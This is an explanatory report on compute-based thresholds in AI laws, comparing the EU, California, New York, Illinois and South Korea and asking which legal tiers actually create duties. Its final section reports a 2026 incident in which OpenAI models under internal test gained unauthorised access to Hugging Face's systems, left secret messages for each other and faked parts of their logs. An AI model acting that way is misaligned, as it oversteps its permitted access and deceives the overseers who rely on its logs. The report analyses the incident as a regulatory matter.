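# AI regulation thresholds that trigger nothing, and why tiering fails in practice

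## What a regulatory threshold is and where AI laws set theirs

A regulatory threshold is a criterion in a law, usually a number, that determines whether a rule applies. Legislators who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models have mostly based the threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all have such a threshold in law, and the US federal government had one until January 2025.

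Such thresholds do not always have an effect. Sometimes no model exceeds the number, or the companies above it have no new duties. In other cases a duty exists but does not cover what goes wrong. A threshold that in practice changes nobody's duties is an inoperative threshold. Naming the parts of a threshold makes it easier to follow how a law can end up with one.

### Threshold, trigger, tier, duty and proxy

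Workplace safety law has a simple example of a regulatory threshold. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to keep logs of work injuries, but it exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from much of that record-keeping. The threshold is ten employees, and the trigger, meaning the property that officials measure, is headcount. Employers above the threshold form a tier, a legal category with its own set of duties, which here means keeping the log. Headcount is also a proxy, because it is easy to measure and stands in for something harder to observe, such as whether a firm has anyone to do the paperwork. The proxy is imperfect. A nine-person roofing crew may well have more accidents than a forty-person warehouse, but only the warehouse has to keep the full log.

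Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny than anyone who does not. They also warn that most risks rise continuously while a threshold applies at a single point, and that lawmakers who need a number will favour quantities they can measure over the risks that worry them.

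The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses training compute as its trigger, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations. Models above it fall into a tier called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the companies responsible for them have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for how much harm the model might cause.

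### A first filter or the final test

A number in a law can be a first filter that officials use to decide where to look more closely, or it can be the final test of who is regulated.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using compute as an initial filter. They propose that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and study the model's risks. The results, such as evaluations of dangerous capabilities, should then determine which protective measures the developer must take. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator require some precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They start with compute because a filter has to work early and with little effort, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet or count the users of one that is not on the market. *The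 role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, reaches the same view, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if lawmakers use compute thresholds at all, the thresholds may work best as an initial screen.

In California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), by contrast, compute is the only part of the definition of a "frontier model" that varies much between large general-purpose models. The full text, reproduced as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, contains no procedure for officials to bring in a smaller model that proved dangerous. In the Act's findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that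 time". Until then, a developer whose model falls below the threshold may report a serious incident to the state but does not have to.

The consequences of a badly placed threshold depend on which of the two uses it serves. If it is a filter and is set too low, some companies file reports about harmless models, and officials read them and take no further action. If it is the final test and is set too high, a dangerous model stays outside the law until the legislature acts again.

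The EU threshold works more like an initial filter. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider can contest that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include parameter count, scores on capability tests and number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

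California's compute threshold determines which developers are in the tier. The Act then requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework in which they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company may change those thresholds as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

### Parameters, FLOP and training compute

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. The parameter count measures the model's size, and training compute measures how much calculation went into training it. The two tend to grow together, but a developer can train a small model for a long time or a large one briefly.

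The usual unit of that work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The American state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", which also includes whole-number arithmetic. Heim and Koessler note that most training currently uses floating-point operations but that this could change.

A FLOP count is a total. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, measured in operations *per second*, and the journal article on compute thresholds compares training compute to the distance that a car has travelled. (The car's speed would then correspond to FLOP per second.) Getting from one to the other takes a multiplication:

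training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in real use × seconds of training

Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, carries out about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week.

To see where the legal thresholds fall, suppose a company does a larger training run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Assume the chips average 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

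10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three and a half times the EU line and about a third of the Californian one, so the same model is in the EU's upper tier but is not a "frontier model" in California. At this rate, the run would cross 10^25 on day 29 and 10^26 on about day 290. The utilisation figure is a guess, but the total would still fall between the two lines at 30% (2.6 × 10^25) or 50% (4.3 × 10^25). A company can calculate this total before it starts training, which is a large part of why legislators like the measure.

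Confusing total compute with computing speed can make a threshold look impossible to reach. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. The 10,000 chips above have a combined top speed of 10^19 operations per second, so a company would need ten million such clusters to reach it, and the category would be empty for the foreseeable future. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives the threshold as cumulative compute, which is demanding but possible for a developer to cross. The two measures are easy to confuse because some rules do set a threshold on speed. The 2023 US executive order, for example, had a separate reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain number of operations per second.

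### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The higher threshold entered law first. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which the article on compute thresholds describes as the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

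The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 13 June 2024. A provider whose model reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Commission guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). They treat a model that generates text, images or video as "general-purpose" once its training passes 10^23 FLOP, which brings its provider under the Act's basic rules for such models.

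Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 marks a known level of danger. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the link between compute and risk is, and they expect a low threshold to cover too many models and a high one too few. They also estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds equals about 20 months of growth.

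The 10^26 threshold in the US executive order remained in use after the order ended. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined a compute threshold with a training cost of $100 million, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The US Commerce Department used 10^26 in an export-control rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have restricted sending the weights of the largest closed models abroad. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The figure was already familiar when California adopted it in SB 53 in September 2025, and New York, Illinois and South Korea now use it too.

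### Four kinds of trigger

Compute is one of several things that a legislator could measure. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers for AI models into four kinds.

Developer-level triggers are based on properties of the company, such as its headcount or revenue; the ten-employee rule is one example. Cost-level triggers are based on the resources used to build the model, such as money, data, energy or compute. Model-level triggers are based on what the finished model can do, for instance how well it finds security holes in software. The American limit on lead in children's products is similar, because a laboratory tests the product itself. Impact-level triggers are based on what happens after release, above all how many people use the model. The EU already regulates online platforms this way, with stricter rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

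They advise starting with the purpose of the law. If legislators want to shield start-ups, a threshold based on revenue or headcount does that directly. If they fear that criminals will misuse certain capabilities, the natural trigger is a test for those capabilities. If they fear large-scale disruption, the natural trigger is how widely a system is used. Compute measures none of these things directly, but governments have used it as a proxy for some mixture of them.

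The appeal of compute as a threshold is its convenience, which Bommasani and colleagues break down into timing, ease of measurement and the possibility of outside checks. A developer can estimate compute before training, but test results arrive only once the model exists, and user numbers come later still. Timing limits what a law can require, because a rule on how to handle training data does little good if the developer learns a year after training ended that the rule applies.

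Outsiders need a way to check whether a rule covers a company. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let each company decide this for itself. The result was widespread "null compliance", where outsiders see no disclosures and cannot tell whether a company is breaking the rule or is not covered by it. Compute is reasonably easy to verify, since data centre operators can in principle confirm how much a customer used. California's SB 53 includes similar considerations. According to the California Department of Technology, the yearly review of the law's definitions must consider how early, simply and verifiably a company can be found to fall under them.

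Actual laws combine these kinds of threshold. The American states use a cost-level trigger, compute, to define a frontier developer. They then use a developer-level trigger, annual revenue above $500 million, to identify the "large frontier developers" who have most of the duties. The EU's main trigger is also cost-level, but the Commission's criteria for designating further models include model-level and impact-level measures.

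### The regimes compared

The three American state laws share their central definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the law into line with California's. The bill text from the New York State Senate repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. That law goes further than the other two by making large developers pay for a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The dates in the table are those in the Illinois General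 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

South Korea set its compute threshold in an enforcement decree under its AI Basic Act. The act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. The government approved a revised decree on 14 July. *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (MLex, 2026) describes changes on matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups, but does not mention the compute threshold.

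| Instrument | Trigger | Number | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Training compute; the Commission can also designate models | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose AI models presumed to have systemic risk | In force; duties for these models apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute; revenue for the upper tier | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
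| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Training compute; revenue for the upper tier | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Frontier developers and large frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Training compute; revenue for the upper tier | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | Signed; company disclosure filings start 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
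| South Korea, AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree | Training compute | At least 10^26 FLOP | Operators of "high-performance" AI systems that affect users or markets in Korea | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Companies training such models | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export-control rule on AI diffusion | Training compute | At least 10^26 operations | Exporters of the weights of closed models | Commerce Department announced rescission in May 2025 |

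The state laws use the word "frontier", which ordinarily describes a model's position relative to other models. Rijo reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies the word to general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A model that meets this definition eventually stops meeting it.

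The EU Act also uses a relative definition, but attaches a number to it. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. California's law uses the number itself as the definition. A relative standard appears only in the instructions for the yearly review, which call for a definition that fits models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Between reviews, and until the legislature acts on one, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however outdated it becomes, while a better model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not qualify.

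## Legal categories that are empty or carry no extra duties

A threshold is inoperative if deleting the category it creates, while leaving the rest of the law alone, would change no company's duties. Anyone can check this on paper by listing real companies' duties with the category and again without it.

A category fails this deletion test if no model or company meets its definition, or if the law gives its members the same duties as everyone else. South Korea's category for the most powerful models was empty when the law took effect, according to the ministry in charge. The lower category in the American state laws does carry its own duties, but the states set almost no penalty for ignoring them.

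The test has to treat each law as if it were the only one, because laws can overlap. From January 2027, New York will require the largest developers to publish much the same safety documents as California does. Deleting only California's category would then leave a company such as Anthropic with nearly the same duties, whereas deleting both states' categories would reduce them considerably.

It also measures duties rather than behaviour. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Without the law, those companies might well continue, but the state could not fine them if they stopped or broke their own rules.

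### South Korea's high-performance category

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes three groups of obligations in South Korea's AI Basic Act. Companies offering generative AI must tell users about it and label some of its output. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, which covers sensitive uses such as healthcare and hiring, must manage risks and provide human oversight. The third group applies to "high-performance" AI and is the only one with a compute threshold.

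*AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, explains that a system must meet all three conditions in Article 24 of the enforcement decree to qualify. Its training must have used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, it must use cutting-edge technology, and it must be likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights.

A model must meet every condition, so each one can only make the category smaller. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations that a company uses solely to design its own chips might well fall outside the category, since it would hardly affect anyone's fundamental rights. A chatbot with twenty million Korean users would also fall outside if its training took 9 × 10^25 operations. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, compute alone is enough for the presumption, and the Commission's other criteria add models.

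Article 32 of the Act requires the company behind a qualifying model to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life cycle, set up a risk-management system, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. No other category in the Act carries quite the same duties, so this one would pass the deletion test if it had any members.

When ministry officials presented the draft decree in September 2025, they said that no model in Korea or abroad met the 10^26 standard but that they expected some to meet it soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Jie reports that the government still believed no existing model met the criteria when the law took effect in January 2026. The reported changes in the revised decree of July 2026 leave the definition unchanged.

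Outside estimates of training compute are hard to reconcile with the September statement. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released before that September, each took several times 10^26 operations to train. Developers rarely publish the figure, so Epoch works from evidence such as the number of chips and the length of training. Its estimates can be well off, but an error large enough to bring both models below the threshold would be surprising.

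The January statement is easier to defend because it concerned the criteria as a whole. The ministry could accept that some models exceed 10^26 and still hold that none is likely to affect fundamental rights widely enough. That would be an odd conclusion about chatbots with very many users, though, and the reported statement does not include the reasoning. Officials may instead have been waiting for a developer to confirm its compute figures. In that case, a single disclosure could bring a model into the category, whereas a narrow reading of the rights condition could keep the category empty however large models become.

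California's compute threshold is practically the same as Korea's. A company that publishes a safety framework because SB 53 requires it to acknowledges that it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. If it offers that model in Korea, it also meets the compute condition there.

Deleting the high-performance category from the Korean law would change only one thing for OpenAI, on the ministry's view of who qualifies. Its representative in Korea would lose the theoretical task of submitting safety results for large-scale models. OpenAI would still have to tell Korean users that they are dealing with generative AI, and label output such as realistic synthetic video. It would also still need the representative, because that duty falls on foreign companies with more than one trillion won (about $660 million) in yearly revenue, and on some smaller ones with many Korean users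 or enough revenue from AI services. The Asia Business Daily names OpenAI and Google as companies that would have to appoint one.

The high-impact category was nearly as empty. Jie reports that the government interprets it as covering fully automated systems in critical sectors, and that no domestic service qualified in January 2026, though cars that can drive themselves without human help in at least some conditions could qualify later. Generative AI was therefore the only one of the three groups with members in Korea when the Act took effect.

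### What would happen to a company that ignored the Korean duties

Even if a model did qualify and its developer did nothing about it, the ministry has promised to hold back from investigations and fines for at least the first year. Shin & Kim describe exceptions for very serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. A missing risk assessment would be unlikely to count unless somebody had already been hurt.

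After the grace period, the ministry could investigate the developer for breaching the safety duty in Article 32, but could not fine it directly. According to Cooley, fines apply only to failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. The ministry would therefore have to order the developer to comply, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The Stimson Center considers that too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies, let alone to one that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. An order to suspend a service would matter far more, and Cooley notes that the ministry can issue one when a service threatens safety.

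Shortly after the ministry published its draft decree, Min (2025) wrote in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry had weakened the law by delaying penalties and narrowing its reach. Min reports that ministry documents described the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". As evidence of the narrower reach, Min cites a compute threshold ten times higher than Europe's and the ministry's decision not to add new uses to the list of high-risk systems. Min expects meaningful oversight to come instead from the data protection law, which has an established enforcement agency. Min was writing before the final decree, and the ministry's statement in January bore out the prediction that very few models would qualify.

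Other critics say the definition is too vague. The Stimson Center reported in July 2026 that the standard for high-performance AI was still unclear, and that South Korea's human rights commission had warned that the decree's vagueness would probably lead to gaps and loopholes. Companies also complain that they cannot tell whether they are covered. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply with the Act, although few if any could have come near 10^26 operations.

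### The case for an empty category

The ministry has a reasonable defence. Kim Kyeong-man, its deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the law passed not because it was perfect but "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," as Jie reports. A government that waits until dangerous models exist has to define them in a hurry, when the companies affected are already selling products. Acting early gives developers time to plan for the rules and officials time to hire people and publish guidance. Korea has already done some of this work. Its AI Safety Institute has existed since November 2024, and the ministry has released guidelines on the safety of advanced AI and runs a help desk for companies, according to the International Trade Administration.

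Waiting also does little harm. An empty category burdens nobody, and if the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing about fourfold a year, a threshold set at four times today's largest run will be crossed within about a year. The Korean officials who expected qualifying models "soon" were relying on this kind of growth.

The defence of an empty category, however, depends on someone noticing when models that belong in it arrive. This looks like the weak point in Korea. If Epoch's estimates are even roughly right, models above the compute threshold existed months before the law took effect, yet the official count stayed at zero. New York and Illinois will partly address this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement with the state. Each state will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone can ask about a company that is missing.

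An empty category also gives a regulator no practice. Until a company submits a risk assessment, officials cannot find out whether their guidance covers the right things, whether their staff can judge the assessment, or how a developer will interpret a phrase like "cutting-edge technology". If they first learn these things from a serious case, the model will already be in use.

The grace period can end no earlier than 22 January 2027. Jie notes that officials may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. The Stimson Center recommends against an extension and would prefer a schedule that phases in enforcement together with higher penalties. Neither choice would settle which models, if any, the ministry considers high-performance.

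### The American order's temporary reporting duty

The 2023 US executive order created a category that had members and carried a real duty, but no permanent rule supported it. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies developing such models had to report to the Commerce Department on their training, security and safety tests.

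The definition was too loose to apply before training, so the order told the department to write technical conditions. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The biology threshold was lower because of the worry that a much smaller specialised model could be just as dangerous in that field.

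In January 2024 the White House announced that the government had begun requiring these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets it demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter. It never finalised the rule, and the basis for the reports ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

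The result of the deletion test depends on the date. During 2024, deleting the category would have freed a company planning a run above 10^26 from reporting to the department, but since January 2025 it would free nobody.

### California's duties for smaller and larger developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes some duties on every frontier developer and others only on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

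A start-up with $40 million in revenue and several billion dollars from investors would become a frontier developer on the day it began a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations. The law counts anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass the compute threshold. No official has to designate the start-up, and it doesn't need to have sold anything.

When the start-up releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the company's website address and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page without being told to. The start-up can include the report in a model card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

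The company's other duties have more substance. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or silence or punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or breaches of the law. The whistleblower rules cover dangers from all of the company's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

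SB 53 does not require the start-up to test the model for dangerous capabilities or to publish the results of any tests it runs. If the start-up's researchers find that the model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, the law forbids the company to lie about this, but the company can still release the model with a transparency report that lists languages and intended uses without mentioning pathogens.

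A large frontier developer such as Anthropic has all of these duties and several more. It must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. Its transparency reports must summarise the model's risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on what it is doing about them.

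The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53's section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers. If the start-up fails to report an incident, it breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. A prosecutor might try to use California's general statute against unlawful business practices, but a court would have to decide whether it applies. Under the whistleblower rules, however, an employee whom the start-up punishes for speaking up can sue, and the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

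The lower category narrowly passes the deletion test. Without it, the start-up would no longer have to publish a basic report or notify the state of incidents, and its staff would lose a protection, but no fines would disappear. For Anthropic, deleting the upper category would remove the requirements for a framework, published risk summaries and reports on internal use, along with every civil penalty in the Act.

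The lower category may also have few members. Training at this scale is expensive, and most companies that can afford it have large revenues or a rich parent, whose revenue counts towards the $500 million if it controls the developer. The most likely members are heavily funded start-ups that do not yet have many customers. These companies have the lightest duties even though they have the least experience of releasing powerful models.

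### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's two groups and its pattern of duties. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and with the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed. "All" means every frontier developer, and "large" means only those with revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
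|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | All | All | All |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All | All | All |
| Do not silence or punish whistleblowers | All | None in the Act | All |
| Offer safety staff an anonymous internal channel | Large | None in the Act | Large |
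| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large | Large | Large |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Large | Large |
| File ownership and contact details and share the state's costs | None | Large | Large |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | None | None | Large, from 2028 |
| Attorney General's civil penalty | Large, up to $1 million per violation | Large, up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Large, up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

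The start-up faces even less legal risk in New York than in California. It must publish the basic report, notify the state of incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act has no whistleblower rules, sets no civil penalty for companies of its size, and rules out private lawsuits based on its provisions. Illinois also reserves its penalties for large developers, but it protects whistleblowers in companies of every size.

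An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law, and it may adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore add duties for the lower category without a new statute, though the Act does not let it extend the penalties to that category. California's emergency services office has a much narrower power, which is to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard.

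The New York and Illinois texts share a small drafting error of a kind that tiers make easy. Each sets a daily fine of $1,000 for operating a "large frontier model" without the required filing, but neither defines that term. They define a frontier model by compute and a large frontier developer by revenue. The term probably means a frontier model that belongs to a large developer, since only large developers have to file, but a company could use the missing definition to contest the fine.

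Illinois's audit is the only major duty that neither of the other states imposes. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit checks whether the company does what its framework commits it to, so an auditor could find full compliance with a framework that demands little.

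Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them. That seems right, and it also means each law will add less on its own. Once all three are fully in force, repealing California's framework requirement would hardly affect Anthropic, which would owe almost the same document to New York, but repealing the Illinois audit would remove a duty that no other law in the table imposes.

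*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. This is a good argument for the upper category, where a company that breaks its published framework risks a fine. It is weaker for the lower category, because smaller frontier developers do not have to make safety commitments. The legislators' stated wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" does not fully explain this difference in duties, since the lower category contains only companies that have trained, or set out to train, a model above the frontier line.

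### The duties that the EU's upper tier adds

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

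Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, after tracking them. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. The exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk, so their providers must meet the two documentation duties as well.

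Without the upper tier of the EU's AI Act, Anthropic would still owe the EU its documentation, copyright policy and training summary, but the Act would no longer require it to test the model for dangers, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents or secure the model's weights. The tier also has members, since Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models trained with about 10^25 operations or more by mid-2025.

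Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Act let the Commission fine them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In the first year, a provider could have ignored Article 55 without risking a fine, much as a company in Korea can during the grace period. In Europe, though, the duties had companies to apply to from the first day, and the law already set the date when the period without fines would end.

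The fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and providers of any size can be liable. The start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be fined up to €15 million in Europe if it released the model there without testing it for systemic risks. In California the same release would be legal if the company published its website address, the supported languages and the other items on the short list.

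## Duties that do not apply when something goes wrong: California and the Hugging Face intrusion

Some companies do qualify as large frontier developers in California, and the state can fine them. Yet SB 53 did not lead to a report in the summer of 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data sets. OpenAI announced the intrusion itself in July.

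On 10 August the State Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 did not cover later disclosures from Anthropic and Meta either, although their models had also got into other organisations' systems.

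Snow was referring to the second of two thresholds that SB 53 applies before a developer has to report anything. The compute threshold determines which models the law covers, and the definition of a "critical safety incident" then determines which events involving those models count.

### The definition applied to the intrusion

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident.

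| Kind of incident | What SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The listed kind of conduct, but no sign of harm on the required scale |
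| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, with two further conditions | Arguable |

OpenAI is clearly a covered developer, and its revenue is far above the $500 million at which fines begin to apply.

The models probably qualify too, though the evidence is indirect. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Soon after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations, including recent OpenAI models. The law also counts the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning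 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

SB 53 covers models that are still inside the company. An incident report must state whether the event involved internal use, so legislators evidently expected reports about unreleased models. But the law leaves a gap for partly trained models. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and has completed 6 × 10^25. The developer is already a frontier developer because it intends to pass the threshold, but its model is not yet a frontier model. If the model broke into another company's systems, the law would encourage but not require the developer to report it.

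### How much harm the law requires

In California, stolen weights or loss of control trigger these duties only if someone is hurt, though one injury is enough. Loss of control is a fair description of what happened at OpenAI, but nobody has reported any injuries.

The catastrophe clause sets a much higher minimum. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

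The intrusion fits the last two descriptions, but nothing public suggests that it cost Hugging Face close to $1 billion. A fall in the company's market value would not count toward that figure, because the law excludes lost equity value from property damage.

A smaller loss does not seem to be enough. The definition refers to a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and that risk has not materialised until one of them happens. A lawyer could argue that any harm from models that posed a catastrophic risk is enough, because the clause sets no minimum of its own for "harm", but this seems strained.

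Together, the minimums give strange results. If a model escaped its developer's control and disabled a lift, injuring one passenger, the developer would have 15 days to report it. But the developer would not have to report the escape if the model instead destroyed $900 million worth of another company's data and hurt nobody, unless the deception clause applied.

SB 53 sets a lower minimum in its whistleblower part, where a separate definition of a critical safety incident includes access to model weights that results in any "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but does not affect what a company must report.

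### The deception clause and the exclusion for evaluations

The deception clause requires no injury or damage. It covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

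There is some evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. A false log misleads anyone who uses it to monitor the model, which here would be OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The exclusion appears only in the deception clause, so it doesn't apply to the other three kinds of incident. It also covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls.

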